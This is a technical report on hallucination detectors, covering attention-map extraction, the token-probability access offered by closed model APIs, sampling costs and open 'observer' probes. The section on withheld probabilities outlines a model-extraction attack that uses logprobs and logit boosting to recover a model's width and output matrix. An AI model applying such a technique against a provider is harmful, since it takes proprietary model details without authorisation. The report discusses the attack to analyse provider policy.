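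Trained detectors are especially vulnerable to this. In OpenHalDet, the same judge labels both the probes' training answers and their test answers. If GPT-4o-mini tends to mark long answers as wrong, SAPLMA can learn to flag long answers, but EigenScore can't because it isn't trained on the labels. OpenHalDet has no detector based on length alone, so it is unclear how much of the probes' lead comes from flagging long answers.

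### Why scores from different benchmarks do not line up

It is tempting to fill the gaps in one benchmark with numbers from another. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, a meta-study published in October, explain why this fails. They describe a score as a property of a detector and a benchmark together:

score = average of μ(Π(d(x, y, E)), ℓ)

The detector *d* reads an input *x*, an answer *y* and any available evidence *E*. A step Π converts its output into the form the benchmark requires, for example by applying a threshold or combining scores for separate claims. The metric μ compares the result with the label ℓ, and the benchmark score is the average over all examples. Two benchmark scores are comparable only if all these parts are sufficiently alike.

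Some benchmarks collect mistakes that models made naturally, while others provoke mistakes by withholding information or insert false statements into correct text. When statements are inserted, a detector may recognise traces of the editing instead of the error. Benchmarks also label different units, from a whole answer to a few characters. In one of Belikova and Rykov's examples, the same prediction of where the error lies scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the labels mark characters, words, names or sentences.

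The choice of metric can reverse a trend. Belikova and Rykov scored one annotator's markings as a prediction against the other annotators' markings. When they changed the reference from text marked by most of the others to text marked by any of them, the score fell from 0.29 to 0.07 on a metric that requires identical boundaries, but rose from 0.41 to 0.75 on a metric that accepts any prediction inside the marked text.

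The three comparisons above show the same problem with whole answers. All three tested semantic entropy on TriviaQA questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B, with a language model as the judge. Its AUROC was 0.83 for Janiak and colleagues, 0.71 in OpenHalDet and 0.53 in UniFact. Scores based on the answer's average logprob had AUROCs of 0.79, 0.91 and 0.75. The tests differed in their prompts, in the number of samples and in whether a refusal counted as an error. A reader who compared semantic entropy in one paper with a logprob score in another could find semantic entropy anywhere from 0.08 better to 0.38 worse.

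## Getting attention maps out of a model you run yourself

A model computes hidden states and logits whenever it generates text, and software can copy them as they appear. In OpenHalDet, SAPLMA, which uses hidden states, took almost no longer to run than perplexity, which uses token probabilities. The model also computes attention, but the fast software most people use for this step never stores the attention maps. Someone running a downloaded model therefore has to do extra work before they can use a detector that needs those maps, such as RAUQ or Lookback Lens.

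### Why fast attention leaves no map

The direct way to compute attention is to build and store the whole map, then use it to average the value vectors. In Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used library for running models, this is the "eager" mode. Hugging Face's *Attention Interface* describes it as a simple matrix multiplication with no optimisation. The library's faster modes perform the same computation, but *Attention backends* explains that they rearrange the mathematics to move less data to and from memory.

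FlashAttention, the best-known fast method, works through the keys in small blocks called tiles. For each query, it does the following:

1. Load one tile of keys and values into the small, fast memory on the GPU's chip.
2. Multiply the query by each key, scale the results and exponentiate them.
3. Add these exponentials to a running total, and add the values, multiplied by their exponentials, to a running sum.
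4. Discard the exponentials and load the next tile.
5. After the last tile, divide the sum by the total.

In the earlier example, the exponentials for "Australia" were 7.39, 2.72 and 1. If the first tile holds "capital" and "of", the total is 10.11 after one tile and 11.11 after two. The final division gives the correct average of the values, but the weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 are never computed separately.

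Getting the maps usually means giving up this speed. According to Hugging Face's *Add support for sdpa*, the fast mode, SDPA, doesn't support returning attention maps, so the library falls back to eager mode with a warning. Choosing eager mode when loading the model avoids relying on that fallback.

### How large the maps are

A model with 32 layers of 32 heads computes 1,024 attention maps for every text. At 8,192 tokens, each map has 8,192 rows and columns. With two bytes per number, they take

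1,024 × 8,192² × 2 bytes ≈ 137 GB

The weights of a model with 8 billion parameters take only about 16 GB in the same format. Leaving out the empty upper half of each map would still require 69 GB. The size grows with the square of the text's length, while a detector that needs one weight per token, head and layer has much smaller requirements:

| Tokens | Full maps | One weight per token, head and layer |
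|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 GB | 2 MB |
| 8,192 | 137 GB | 17 MB |
| 32,768 | 2,199 GB | 67 MB |

RAUQ reads only the answer's tokens, so it needs about 2 MB for a 1,000-token answer, however long the prompt is.

A program can avoid storing everything by reducing each layer's maps to the numbers it needs before the next layer runs. It then holds at most one layer's maps at a time, which take 4.3 GB at 8,192 tokens. The toolkit LM-Polygraph takes a simpler but more wasteful approach. Its *attention_forward_pass* source code collects the maps from every layer and converts them to 32-bit numbers, which would take 275 GB for the same text. Its *attention_score* source code then uses only one middle layer by default.

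For RAUQ, LM-Polygraph's *greedy_probs* source code stores only the attention between the answer's own tokens, but as 64-bit numbers. A 1,000-token answer takes 8.2 GB, though the *rauq* source code uses only one diagonal of each map, about 8 MB in total. The memory use is manageable for short benchmark answers. Scoring one text at a time is safer, because the code uses the first text's attention weights for every text in a batch.

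The code also helps clarify which step's attention weights RAUQ uses, which its definition leaves ambiguous. The code uses the weight on the preceding token at the step where the model chooses the current token. If the published examples used the same weights, the drop at "falcon" occurred while the model was choosing that word, so it could have contributed to the error.

### Recovering single weights and sums

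A program can recover any single weight without the rest of the map. Write the scaled product of a query and a key as sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ / √d. The attention weight is then

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ − Zᵢ), with Zᵢ = ln Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

Z, the row's normaliser, is the logarithm of the running total that FlashAttention already computes. Some fast kernels (low-level programs that run on the GPU) can return it. For "Australia", Z is ln 11.11 = 2.41, so the weight on "of" is exp(1 − 2.41) = 0.24, as before.

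RAUQ therefore needs only one extra dot product per token, head and layer. The keys are already in memory because the model keeps them for later tokens. The model normally discards the queries, so the program has to capture them after the model has added position information and applied any normalisation.

The share of attention on a source document takes two normalisers, one over all the tokens and one over the source's tokens alone:

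share on the source = exp(Z_source − Z)

If the source were "capital of", Z_source would be ln 10.11 = 2.31 and the share would be exp(2.31 − 2.41), or about 0.91, which matches the sum of the two weights, 0.67 + 0.24. The lookback ratio can be computed from the share on the whole prompt and the number of tokens before and after the answer begins.

Van Dijk's measure of how far attention is from an even spread also works without a map. It needs the entropy of each row, which is

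H = Z − Σⱼ aⱼsⱼ

The sum equals q·(Σⱼ aⱼkⱼ) / √d, so a program can get it by running the fast kernel with the keys in place of the values. In the example, the sum is 1.58 and the entropy is 2.41 − 1.58 = 0.83, the same as before.

LapEigvals is harder because it uses the attention each token receives, which is a sum down a column of the map. A program would have to go through the tiles again, compute each weight using its normaliser and add it to its column's total. This needs a custom kernel but little memory.

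The detectors fall into these groups, with memory figures for a text of 8,192 tokens that ends in a 1,000-token answer:

| What the detector needs | Detectors | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| A few chosen weights | RAUQ, Attention Score, TAD, uncertainty heads, SAT Probe, Contextualized Sequence Likelihood | Up to about 20 MB |
| Sums along rows | Lookback Lens, van Dijk's divergence | About 2 MB |
| Sums down columns | LapEigvals | About 17 MB |
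| Whole rows for the answer | Focus, UQAC, ReDeEP, ICR probe | About 16 GB |
| The whole map | LEMON | 137 GB |

The detectors in the last two rows search for the strongest links, compare whole distributions or use every link separately, so they need the attention weights themselves, not just a few sums. A program can still process many of them one layer at a time.

*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that selective reading works in practice, although its tool has a different purpose, which is to identify the parts of a prompt that an answer used. The tool recomputes only the attention rows for the answer, using 32-bit numbers so that very small weights do not round to zero. For each part of the prompt, it keeps three numbers per head, based on the average and highest shares of attention that part receives. For Qwen3 8B, that makes 3,456 numbers per part, however long the text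 is. Averaging the heads in each layer would save more space, but it lowered the paper's accuracy measure, an average of two F1 scores, by 6.6 to 13.7 points.

### What serving software returns

Transformers is convenient for experiments. To serve a model to many users at once, operators more often use faster programs such as vLLM and SGLang. In 2026, the three return the following:

| Software | Logprobs | Hidden states | Attention maps |
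|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | Yes, for the full vocabulary | Yes, for every layer | Yes, in eager mode |
| vLLM | Yes | Yes, for chosen layers, saved to files | No standard option |
| SGLang | Yes | Yes, if the operator enables them | No standard option |

Hidden states used to be difficult to get from vLLM. According to the vLLM project, earlier workarounds called the program's internal functions and had to turn off features such as prefix caching, which reuses work when prompts begin the same way. The built-in option removes much of this difficulty. Its developers wanted hidden states mainly for training small models that speed up generation, but they also list analyzing model internals as a use.

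According to vLLM's *extract hidden states*, the option for including output tokens is off by default, so a probe that reads the answer needs it turned on. vLLM also returns the last layer's hidden states without the model's final normalisation, which Transformers usually applies. If a last-layer probe such as MIND was trained on vectors from Transformers, the user would therefore need to apply that normalisation to vLLM's vectors first.

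A vLLM user who wants attention maps has to modify the server's code or run the text again in other software. LM-Polygraph doesn't collect attention when the model runs on vLLM, so its version of RAUQ doesn't work there.

### Running the finished text through the model again

A fast server can generate the answer, and Transformers can then recover the attention weights in a second pass. The user joins the prompt and the finished answer and runs them through the same model. The tokens must exactly match those from the first pass, including any system prompt and the markers that separate the speakers' turns.

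The attention measurements that Xu and colleagues recorded during generation differed from those of a later pass by at most 0.0000031.

A second pass repeats the original computation but takes much less time than generation because the model can process all the tokens at once. In tests by Xu and colleagues, it took a median of 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per text on four models with up to about 8 billion parameters. Longer texts take more time, and on a busy server the second pass takes capacity from other requests.

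The second pass can also skip the prompt's part of the map. A program can process the prompt with a fast kernel, keep the prompt's keys and values, and switch to eager mode for the answer. For a 1,000-token answer at the end of an 8,192-token text, one layer's maps then take about 0.5 GB instead of 4.3 GB.

The main drawback is that the score is available only after the answer is complete, too late to stop the model partway through. An operator could save time by rerunning only the answers with low token probabilities, but this would skip errors with high token probabilities, which other signals might catch.

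### The baseline for RAUQ's 0.3% overhead

Vazhentsev and colleagues measured 1.17 seconds per answer with RAUQ and 1.16 without it, processing one text at a time on an H100 GPU. In their description of the timing test, they do not say which attention mode they used.

The timing test may have used LM-Polygraph, which several of the same researchers helped develop. Its standard generation code requests attention maps by default, even for detectors that do not use them. If the test used this default, the baseline also included the time spent collecting attention, and the 0.3% covers only RAUQ's own calculations. The figure would then be of little use for estimating the slowdown from switching from FlashAttention to eager mode. The answers were also short, limited to 256 tokens for school maths and 128 or fewer for everything else, so the overhead could be much higher for long texts.

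Xu and colleagues found that recording attention while Qwen3 8B generated text added 2.1% to the median time and 3.8% at the 90th percentile, including the time spent collecting the measurements. However, the model did its internal calculations in 32-bit numbers, and FlashAttention supports only 16-bit formats, so their baseline did not use FlashAttention either. Recovering single attention weights should still take little time because it adds little arithmetic, but anyone planning to use RAUQ on long documents should time it against their own server's normal speed.

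### Models with little or no attention

Some newer models replace many of their attention layers with layers that need less computation. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, which Xu and colleagues tested, has 42 layers, of which only four use attention. Another 21 are Mamba2 layers, which carry information forward in a summary of fixed size. Each new token adds to the summary, and some of the older content fades.

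A Mamba2 layer still has a number that resembles an attention weight:

weight of an earlier token = match × strength of writing × share kept since then

Suppose the match is 0.8, the strength is 1 and each of the next five tokens keeps 90% of the summary. The weight is 0.8 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.47. If one of those tokens keeps only 10%, the weight falls to about 0.05. That token changes the output by erasing earlier content, even if the model takes no information from it, but a map of these weights would not show which token erased the content. The weights can also be negative and do not have to add up to one, so formulas designed for attention would not apply directly.

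Xu and colleagues got useful results from Nemotron by reading only its four attention layers. Their accuracy measure was 81.1 for Nemotron, compared with 84.1 to 86.7 for three ordinary transformers. The models also differ in other ways, so having fewer attention layers may not explain the whole gap.

RAUQ would need changes for such a model. It uses the middle third of the layers, which might contain few attention layers or none, and LM-Polygraph's code is written for models that return a map from every layer. Attention maps can also be limited in models that keep attention in every layer. In most layers of Gemma 4 E2B, each token can attend only to a window of recent tokens. The window always includes the preceding token, so RAUQ can still read the weight it needs, but Lookback Lens would measure no attention in those layers to a source outside the window.

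A model without attention layers still has token probabilities and hidden states, so perplexity and probes can still be used. RAUQ could replace attention weights with Layer Integrated Gradients, which worked almost as well, but computing them requires extra passes through the model and would remove much of RAUQ's speed advantage.

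## What closed models return to their customers

A customer of a closed model gets only what its maker's interface returns, which for the strongest models in late 2026 is usually just text. Someone who runs a downloaded model can, with enough effort, read all of its internal signals.

### Three providers in late 2026

OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 models return token probabilities (logprobs) only when reasoning is turned off. Customers choose how much a model reasons before it answers, on a scale that runs up to "max" and, for some models, down to "none". At every setting except "none", OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for logprobs, as well as the temperature and top_p settings (top_p limits sampling to the most likely tokens). GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer "none", so they never return logprobs. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, but the logprobs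 are for an answer produced without reasoning, which is different from the one the model would have given with reasoning on.

P(True) avoids part of this problem. A customer could have GPT-6.1 Terra answer a question with reasoning on, then send the question and answer back with reasoning off and read the probability of the reply "True".

OpenAI released a newer top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026. This model also rejects requests that turn reasoning off, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, so it does not return logprobs either, unless OpenAI has changed its rule on them.

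Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface that lets software written for OpenAI's models run on Claude. The interface ignores requests for logprobs, so a program that asks for them gets a normal answer and no error. Anthropic names an equivalent in its native interface for some other ignored settings, such as the one for JSON output, but not for logprobs. Each request returns exactly one answer.

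On Google's developer forum, J_Kvt's post *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* asked whether the absence of logprobs from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash was a bug or a decision. Google's reply was "WAI" (working as intended), and it explained that 3.x models no longer return logprobs. The reply doesn't cover the newer Gemini 4 models. Firerun's *Gemini 4 Hydrogen Reaches Firebase AI Logic and Rejects Old Settings* (2026) reports that one of them, used through Google's app platform Firebase, reasons at a high level by default and rejects the "minimal" setting.

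| Model | Token probabilities |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Probably not |
| Claude, through the OpenAI-compatible interface | No |
| Gemini 3.x | No |
| Gemini 4 | Unclear |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes, with interruptions |

### How access changed after 2023

In 2023, Manakul and colleagues could compare SelfCheckGPT with GPT-3's token probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues had none from GPT-4 when they tested semantic entropy on it. OpenAI later gave customers token probabilities from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, in the form of logarithms called logprobs. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes using logprobs as a sign of confidence in answers based on retrieved documents, and losing them on switching to GPT-5 mini. Another user replied that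 no OpenAI reasoning model had offered logprobs since the first, o1-preview, came out in 2024. OpenAI's customers therefore lost token probabilities gradually, as reasoning models replaced non-reasoning ones.

Some token probabilities became available again with GPT-5.1, which lets customers turn reasoning off, but access was unreliable. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer tested four models and got the chosen token's logprob from all of them. Asking for two or more alternatives worked on GPT-5.1 but caused a server error on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4. Another developer later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 mini still failed. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a third developer reports getting an empty list of logprobs whenever the model had to answer in a fixed JSON format. Customers could still have computed perplexity despite the server errors, because it needs only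 the chosen token's probability, but they could not have used claim-conditioned probability or HALT, which also need the alternatives.

Google's customers had similar trouble. One developer in *Get logprobs at output token level* reached a daily limit after three requests, and another got errors from several Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 models. Google then officially launched logprobs on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, in July 2025. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced that "The model's reasoning is no longer a black box" and explained how to get up to 20 alternatives per token. Dong recommended using logprobs much as a gray-box detector does. A customer could accept a classification only if its probability was above 90%, or average an answer's logprobs to judge how well a retrieved document supported it.

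According to *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro returned logprobs, then began rejecting the same requests overnight. One developer in that thread also lost them on Gemini 2.5, though J_Kvt found that Gemini 2.5 Flash worked. A developer in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* says access came and went for almost a year. A detector that depends on logprobs can therefore stop working even if the customer's code has not changed, so it needs a text-only fallback.

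### Possible reasons for withholding probabilities

Neither OpenAI's guide nor the reply on Google's forum gives a reason. One possibility is that probabilities reveal parts of the model. Research published in 2024 showed how, using the model's last step, in which it multiplies a hidden state h by a large matrix W:

logits = W h

Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the hidden state has 4,096 entries. Every list of logits has 100,000 numbers, but all the lists lie in a space of only 4,096 dimensions. Someone who collects 5,000 lists will find that only 4,096 of them are linearly independent, which reveals the size of the hidden state. The same lists also determine W, the matrix that turns hidden states into logits, except for an unknown change of coordinates.

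Interfaces return only the top few token probabilities, but some also let customers raise the logit of any token. A large enough boost brings a token into the top few, where the customer can read its logprob and subtract the effect of the boost. Repeating this for every token recovers the full set of probabilities. The attack needs both logprobs and adjustable logits, and Anthropic's compatibility interface ignores requests for either.

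The attack exposes the model's width and last matrix, not the layers that do most of the computation. It also doesn't explain the timing, since Google launched logprobs on Vertex AI a year after the research appeared. Providers may also be concerned about competitors, because 20 probabilities per token contain much more information than the text alone and would help someone train a cheaper copy of the model. But OpenAI still offers logprobs on smaller models when reasoning is off, which suggests that reasoning is a factor in the decision. Listing the most likely tokens at every step would reveal the hidden reasoning, though OpenAI could still return probabilities for the visible answer alone.

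### Detectors that no longer work

The strongest closed models have largely stopped offering gray-box access. Perplexity, token entropy, SAR, claim-conditioned probability and HALT all need token probabilities, which GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.x do not return. Semantic entropy can still be used, but only in the version that counts answers, and P(True) can give only a yes-or-no verdict.

Research papers have been slow to reflect this. In a manuscript from September 2026, Wilson and Akrout describe token probabilities as "commonly exposed by commercial LLM APIs", although their introduction calls gray-box methods impractical for many commercial models. GPT-4o did return token probabilities, and some smaller models still do if the customer turns reasoning off. Whether a detector labeled as suitable for commercial APIs will work therefore depends on the model and its reasoning setting.

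How much detection accuracy a customer loses without token probabilities is uncertain. In OpenHalDet, the benefit of these probabilities varied by model, and the main tests used models far smaller than the closed ones that have stopped returning them.

### The price of ten samples

Text-only detectors that compare samples still work, but reasoning makes each sample expensive because providers count it as output, even when the customer never sees it. An example response from GPT-5.6 Sol on Cloudflare's developer site lists 32 reasoning tokens among its 182 output tokens, and harder questions can take thousands of reasoning tokens.

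Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, gives GPT-6.2 Astra's prices as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Suppose a question has 200 tokens, the answer has 50, and the model reasons for 1,000 tokens first:

| | With reasoning | If the model answered directly |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | $0.044 | $0.004 |
| Ten extra samples | $0.44 | $0.04 |
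| Ten extra samples for each of 1,000 answers | $436 | $36 |

Ten extra samples cost ten times as much as the answer with or without reasoning, but the dollar amount is 12 times higher with reasoning. Taking three samples per answer would cut the bill for 1,000 answers to $131. OpenAI also charges half price for batch requests, according to TrustList, but those suit a nightly audit better than a conversation.

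Long documents add to the cost, because the customer must resend the document with each sample. Reading a 20,000-token document ten more times costs $1.60 at the normal price. TrustList lists a price of $0.40 per million tokens for input that the provider has stored from an earlier request. At that price, the ten readings cost $0.08, plus about $0.04 to store the document. Storing the document doesn't reduce the cost of reasoning, because each sample needs its own.

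A customer could also save money by asking for less reasoning in the extra samples. Those samples would then measure how uncertain the model is when it reasons less. Its answers might vary on a question that it answers reliably at full effort, and the detector would flag a good answer.

### Fixed settings and hidden reasoning

SelfCheckGPT uses temperature 0 to generate the answer being checked and temperature 1 for the other samples. Customers of reasoning models often cannot set the temperature. *openai chat completions*, a third-party reference, lists temperature as fixed at 1 for OpenAI's reasoning models up to GPT-5.2, and says that they reject requests for several answers at once. A temperature of 1 works well enough for the extra samples, but it makes the answer being checked a random sample too, so that answer may be one of the model's less likely ones.

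Customers also can't raise the temperature above 1 through Anthropic's compatibility interface, which treats any higher value as 1. A higher temperature can produce more varied samples when a model keeps repeating a wrong answer. Suppose a model that answers directly gives one wrong answer a probability of 0.95 and the right answer 0.05. At temperature 1, ten samples all repeat the wrong answer 60% of the time. A temperature of 2 halves the logits, changing the probabilities to 0.81 and 0.19, and ten samples then all agree only 13% of the time. The higher temperature would also produce more disagreement about correct answers, so it isn't clear that detection would improve overall.

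When a model reasons before it answers, the logprobs of the visible answer would reflect only the one line of reasoning the model wrote. Ten complete samples include ten separate lines of reasoning, so the share that reach the same answer estimates that answer's probability over all the reasoning the model might have followed. Losing logprobs may therefore matter less to a customer when the model reasons first than when it answers directly. Ten samples give only a rough estimate, though, with a standard error of 0.14 if the true probability is 0.7.

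Reading the hidden reasoning would help a customer explain why samples disagree. If six samples give 26 and four give 28, the customer might find the step where the calculations diverge and check it. Anthropic's compatibility interface returns none of Claude's reasoning, and its native interface offers summaries. A summary might omit the faulty step, and two summaries might differ because of the summarising rather than the reasoning.

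The amount of reasoning can also vary between samples. Current Claude models adjust when and how deeply they reason, so one sample may follow long reasoning and another short reasoning. Disagreement between the samples could reflect this difference as well as a lack of knowledge.

### Open-weight models on other companies' servers

Many companies host open-weight models for paying customers, who get an intermediate level of access. A host that uses vLLM or SGLang can offer logprobs or even hidden states with little extra work, but it may return only text.

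A customer can also recover the missing signals without the host's help. Because the weights are public, the customer can run the host's saved answers through another copy of the model. The customer can do this for only some answers, such as those about money or health.

The two copies of the model have to match. Hosts sometimes store weights with fewer bits per number to save memory, which slightly changes the model's hidden states and probabilities. The customer also needs the exact prompt, including anything the host added to it. If the model or prompt differs, the second pass still gives a score, but not for the exact model and prompt that produced the answer.

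### Scores that the provider computes

The maker of a closed model has access to every internal signal, so it could run a detector itself and return only the score. A linear probe would add very little computation. It takes 4,096 multiplications per token for a hidden state with 4,096 entries, while a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 7 billion. Returning one number per answer would also reveal far less about the model than returning 20 logprobs per token.

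Customers would have to take such a score largely on trust, because they could not see which subjects the provider had used to train the probe, and probes can lose much of their accuracy on unfamiliar subjects. They could still test the score by marking a few hundred of their own answers and measuring its AUROC, as with any other detector.

The OpenAI, Anthropic and Google documentation described above lists no such score. OpenAI does have similar systems that check GPT-6 Astra in the background for misalignment (behaviour that departs from what its developers or users intend) and trigger alerts. OpenAI's guide does not specify whether these systems use internal signals or only text.

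Some services already return a confidence score using black-box detection, which needs no access to the model's internals. Box (2026), a document storage company, extracts information such as names and amounts from customers' files and attaches a confidence score to each item. To compute the score, Box runs language models several times and measures how well the responses agree. It then calibrates the result so that a score of 0.875 should mean an 87.5% chance that the item is right.

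OpenAI also sells probabilities in another form through its Decisions API, which left its test phase in October 2026 and uses GPT-6 Luna to answer questions with a fixed set of answers. One type of question returns the probability that a condition is true, and a single request can contain up to 400 questions (*OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna*, 2026). In *Release*, Willison (2026) asked whether a picture of two pelicans contained any mammals and got a probability of 0.0.

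A customer could send the tool an answer from GPT-6.2 Astra and ask whether each claim in it is true, a method that resembles P(True). Willison gives the price as 10 cents per million input tokens, with no charge for output, so checking 1,000 short answers would cost about 3 cents, compared with $436 for ten samples each. But OpenAI presents the tool as a way to classify inputs and route requests, and a probability that works well for sorting documents may be poorly calibrated for facts. The probability also comes from Luna, so it reflects Luna's estimate of whether the claim is true, not how uncertain Astra was when it wrote it.

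## Reading a closed model's answers with an open model

A customer who can't run a closed model's answer back through that model can run it through an open-weight one instead. The customer gives the open model the source document, the question and the finished answer, and a detector uses the hidden states or attention maps that the open model computes for this text. The model that generated the answer is called the generator, and the open model is called the observer. The observer doesn't generate any text, so the check takes one or two forward passes. The customer can use the same detector for every closed model.

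### Borrowing another model's confidence

The idea goes back to 2023, when GPT-4 and Claude returned no token probabilities. Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, took a closed model's answer to a multiple-choice question and paired it with the probability that Llama 2 70B gave to its own answer to the same question. These are the AUROCs, averaged over 12 sets of questions:

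| Model that answered | Its stated confidence | Llama 2's probability | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Claude 1.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

Llama 2 did not receive GPT-4's answer as input, so the score would be the same whichever option GPT-4 had picked. The score measures how hard the question is for Llama 2, which helps only if the same questions are hard for both models. GPT-4's correctness on each question had a correlation of 0.39 with that of Llama 2 70B, and 0.19 with that of the weaker 13B version.

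The benefit shrank as the generator got stronger, from 0.19 for GPT-3.5 to 0.01 for GPT-4. On TruthfulQA, Llama 2's probability had an AUROC of 0.54 for GPT-4's answers, compared with 0.67 for GPT-4's stated confidence. GPT-4 stated a confidence of exactly 0.9 for half of all questions, so combining the two scores helped mainly by breaking ties.

### The Grounding Probe

Later detectors have the observer read the answer itself. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, describe one for answers based on supplied documents:

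1. Join the documents, the question and the answer into one text and run it through an open model.
2. Take the hidden states at one layer near the middle, for the answer's tokens only, and average them into a single vector h.
3. Standardise each entry of h by subtracting its mean μ over the training answers and dividing by its standard deviation σ.
4. Project the result onto the 512 directions along which the training vectors vary most.
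5. Apply logistic regression to these 512 numbers to estimate the chance that the documents fail to support some part of the answer.

With the 512 directions as the columns of a matrix W, steps 3 and 4 are

z = (h − μ) / σ

x = Wᵀz

The projection limits overfitting. The largest observer, Qwen2.5 14B, has hidden states with 5,120 entries, and there were only 15,090 training answers. Without the projection, its probe had an AUROC of 0.9995 on the training answers but only 0.80 on new ones. With the projection, it scored 0.894 on new answers. A stronger penalty on large weights worked about as well.

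The answers come from RAGTruth, a benchmark in which six models from 2023 answer questions, summarise articles and describe data records, and people have marked every unsupported passage. On the 2,700 test answers, the AUROCs were:

| Detector | Trained on RAGTruth's labels | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the observer (four models) | No | 0.42 to 0.73 |
| MiniCheck, a ready-made fact-checking model | No | 0.66 |
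| LettuceDetect, a text classifier | Yes | 0.864 |
| Grounding Probe (four observers) | Yes | 0.879 to 0.894 |
| Grounding Probe and LettuceDetect, averaged | Yes | 0.924 |

With each of the four models, the probe scored at least 0.166 higher than asking the same observer whether the answer was supported. Rathmayr and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain information missing from the observer's verdict. But the probe was trained on thousands of labelled answers, while the observer was asked using a single untuned prompt, which did worse than chance on Llama 3.1 8B.

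LettuceDetect is a fairer comparison because it was trained on the same labels as the probe. It reads only text and has 396 million parameters, yet the probe leads it by only 0.015 to 0.030. Much of the probe's larger lead over asking the observer therefore probably comes from the labels, as it may in OpenHalDet. No current frontier model was tested as the judge. Averaging the scores of the probe and LettuceDetect works better than using either alone, so the two make different mistakes. The probe's advantage is largest on summaries, at 0.838 against 0.746.

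### New generators and rare errors

Rathmayr and colleagues left each of the six generators out of training in turn to test the probe on a generator it had not seen. The average AUROC hardly changed, and they estimated the possible loss at about 0.02. All six generators date from 2023, so this is only weak evidence about how the probe would perform on answers from the closed models of late 2026.

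The two closed generators were harder to check than the open ones. The 14B observer's probe had an AUROC of 0.811 on GPT-4's answers and 0.824 on GPT-3.5's, compared with 0.842 to 0.916 on the four open models' answers. The average over the six generators is 0.857, lower than the 0.894 for all the answers together. The share of answers with unsupported content ranged from 9% to 56% across generators, so a detector raises its combined AUROC merely by scoring Llama 2's answers above GPT-4's, which doesn't help a customer who uses a single model.

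Rare errors also cause many false alarms. On the two closed generators, the probe's F1 at its default threshold was only about 0.40. GPT-4 had 42 answers with unsupported content among 450. Suppose a detector catches 30 of them and wrongly flags 76 of the other 408:

F1 = 2 × 30 / (106 flagged + 42 errors) = 0.41

Only 28% of the detector's alarms are correct. If the generator made errors in half of its answers, a detector with the same detection and false-alarm rates would have an F1 of 0.75. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the customer would need labeled answers from that generator to choose it well.

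The probes' performance also depends on the kind of text. Rathmayr and colleagues tested them on HaluEval, another benchmark, without retraining them. The AUROC was 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering, 0.68 to 0.80 on dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries, even though the training data included summaries.

### Proxy analyzers and attention to the source

Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026) had published a related method five months earlier in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*. It measures how much each of the observer's attention heads attends to the source and how widely that attention is spread. It also uses the size of the hidden states and feed-forward updates, how token predictions change between layers, and several measures of the text itself. A group of classifiers combines these measurements.

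The observer's size made little difference. Across seven observers with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, the best AUROC on RAGTruth ranged from 0.814 to 0.837. The smallest, Qwen2.5 0.5B, scored 0.825, slightly above Llama 3 8B at 0.819. Comparing an answer with a short document apparently does not require a large model.

Attention to the source was the most important signal, accounting for about 50% of the total input importance in one of the classifiers, a random forest. However, the method measures this attention separately for every head, and these measurements make up 42% to 48% of all the inputs. Their share of the importance is therefore close to what it would be if every input were equally useful.

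Weighting the heads gives better evidence that this attention is informative. Singh and colleagues weighted each head based on how well it separated good from bad training answers. The weighted sum beat a plain average of the heads by 0.43 to 0.52 AUROC. A lead of 0.52 means the plain average scored below 0.5, worse than chance, so averaging can remove the signal entirely, much as summing the heads weakened LLM-Check's Attention Score.

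Results were weaker on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark left out of training. The AUROC was 0.73 to 0.77, and a version of MiniCheck was 5 to 8 percentage points more accurate. Singh and colleagues attribute the weaker results to source length, since they cut the sources to 1,200 characters for training and those in LLM-AggreFact average about 3,000.

### Whether the comparison with ReDeEP is fair

Singh and colleagues report that their analyzers beat ReDeEP, which reads the generator's own attention and hidden states, by 7 to 10 AUROC points on RAGTruth. The comparison isn't a fair one, so it doesn't show that a customer loses nothing by reading a different model. The analyzers' classifiers were trained on 10,563 labelled RAGTruth answers, while ReDeEP's score uses none of the benchmark's training labels, according to Rathmayr and colleagues. The analyzers also take the score of HHEM, a ready-made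 hallucination detector, as an input, so some of their accuracy may not come from the observer's internal signals.

The test answers also differed. Singh and colleagues split 15,090 RAGTruth answers into training, validation and test sets. The benchmark's official training set has exactly that many answers, so they probably did not use the official test set. RAGTruth has six answers for each source, one from each generator. Unless the split kept those six together, the classifiers were tested on sources that also appeared in their training data. The test set also mixed answers from all six generators, which raises AUROC, while each of ReDeEP's published scores is for a single Llama model.

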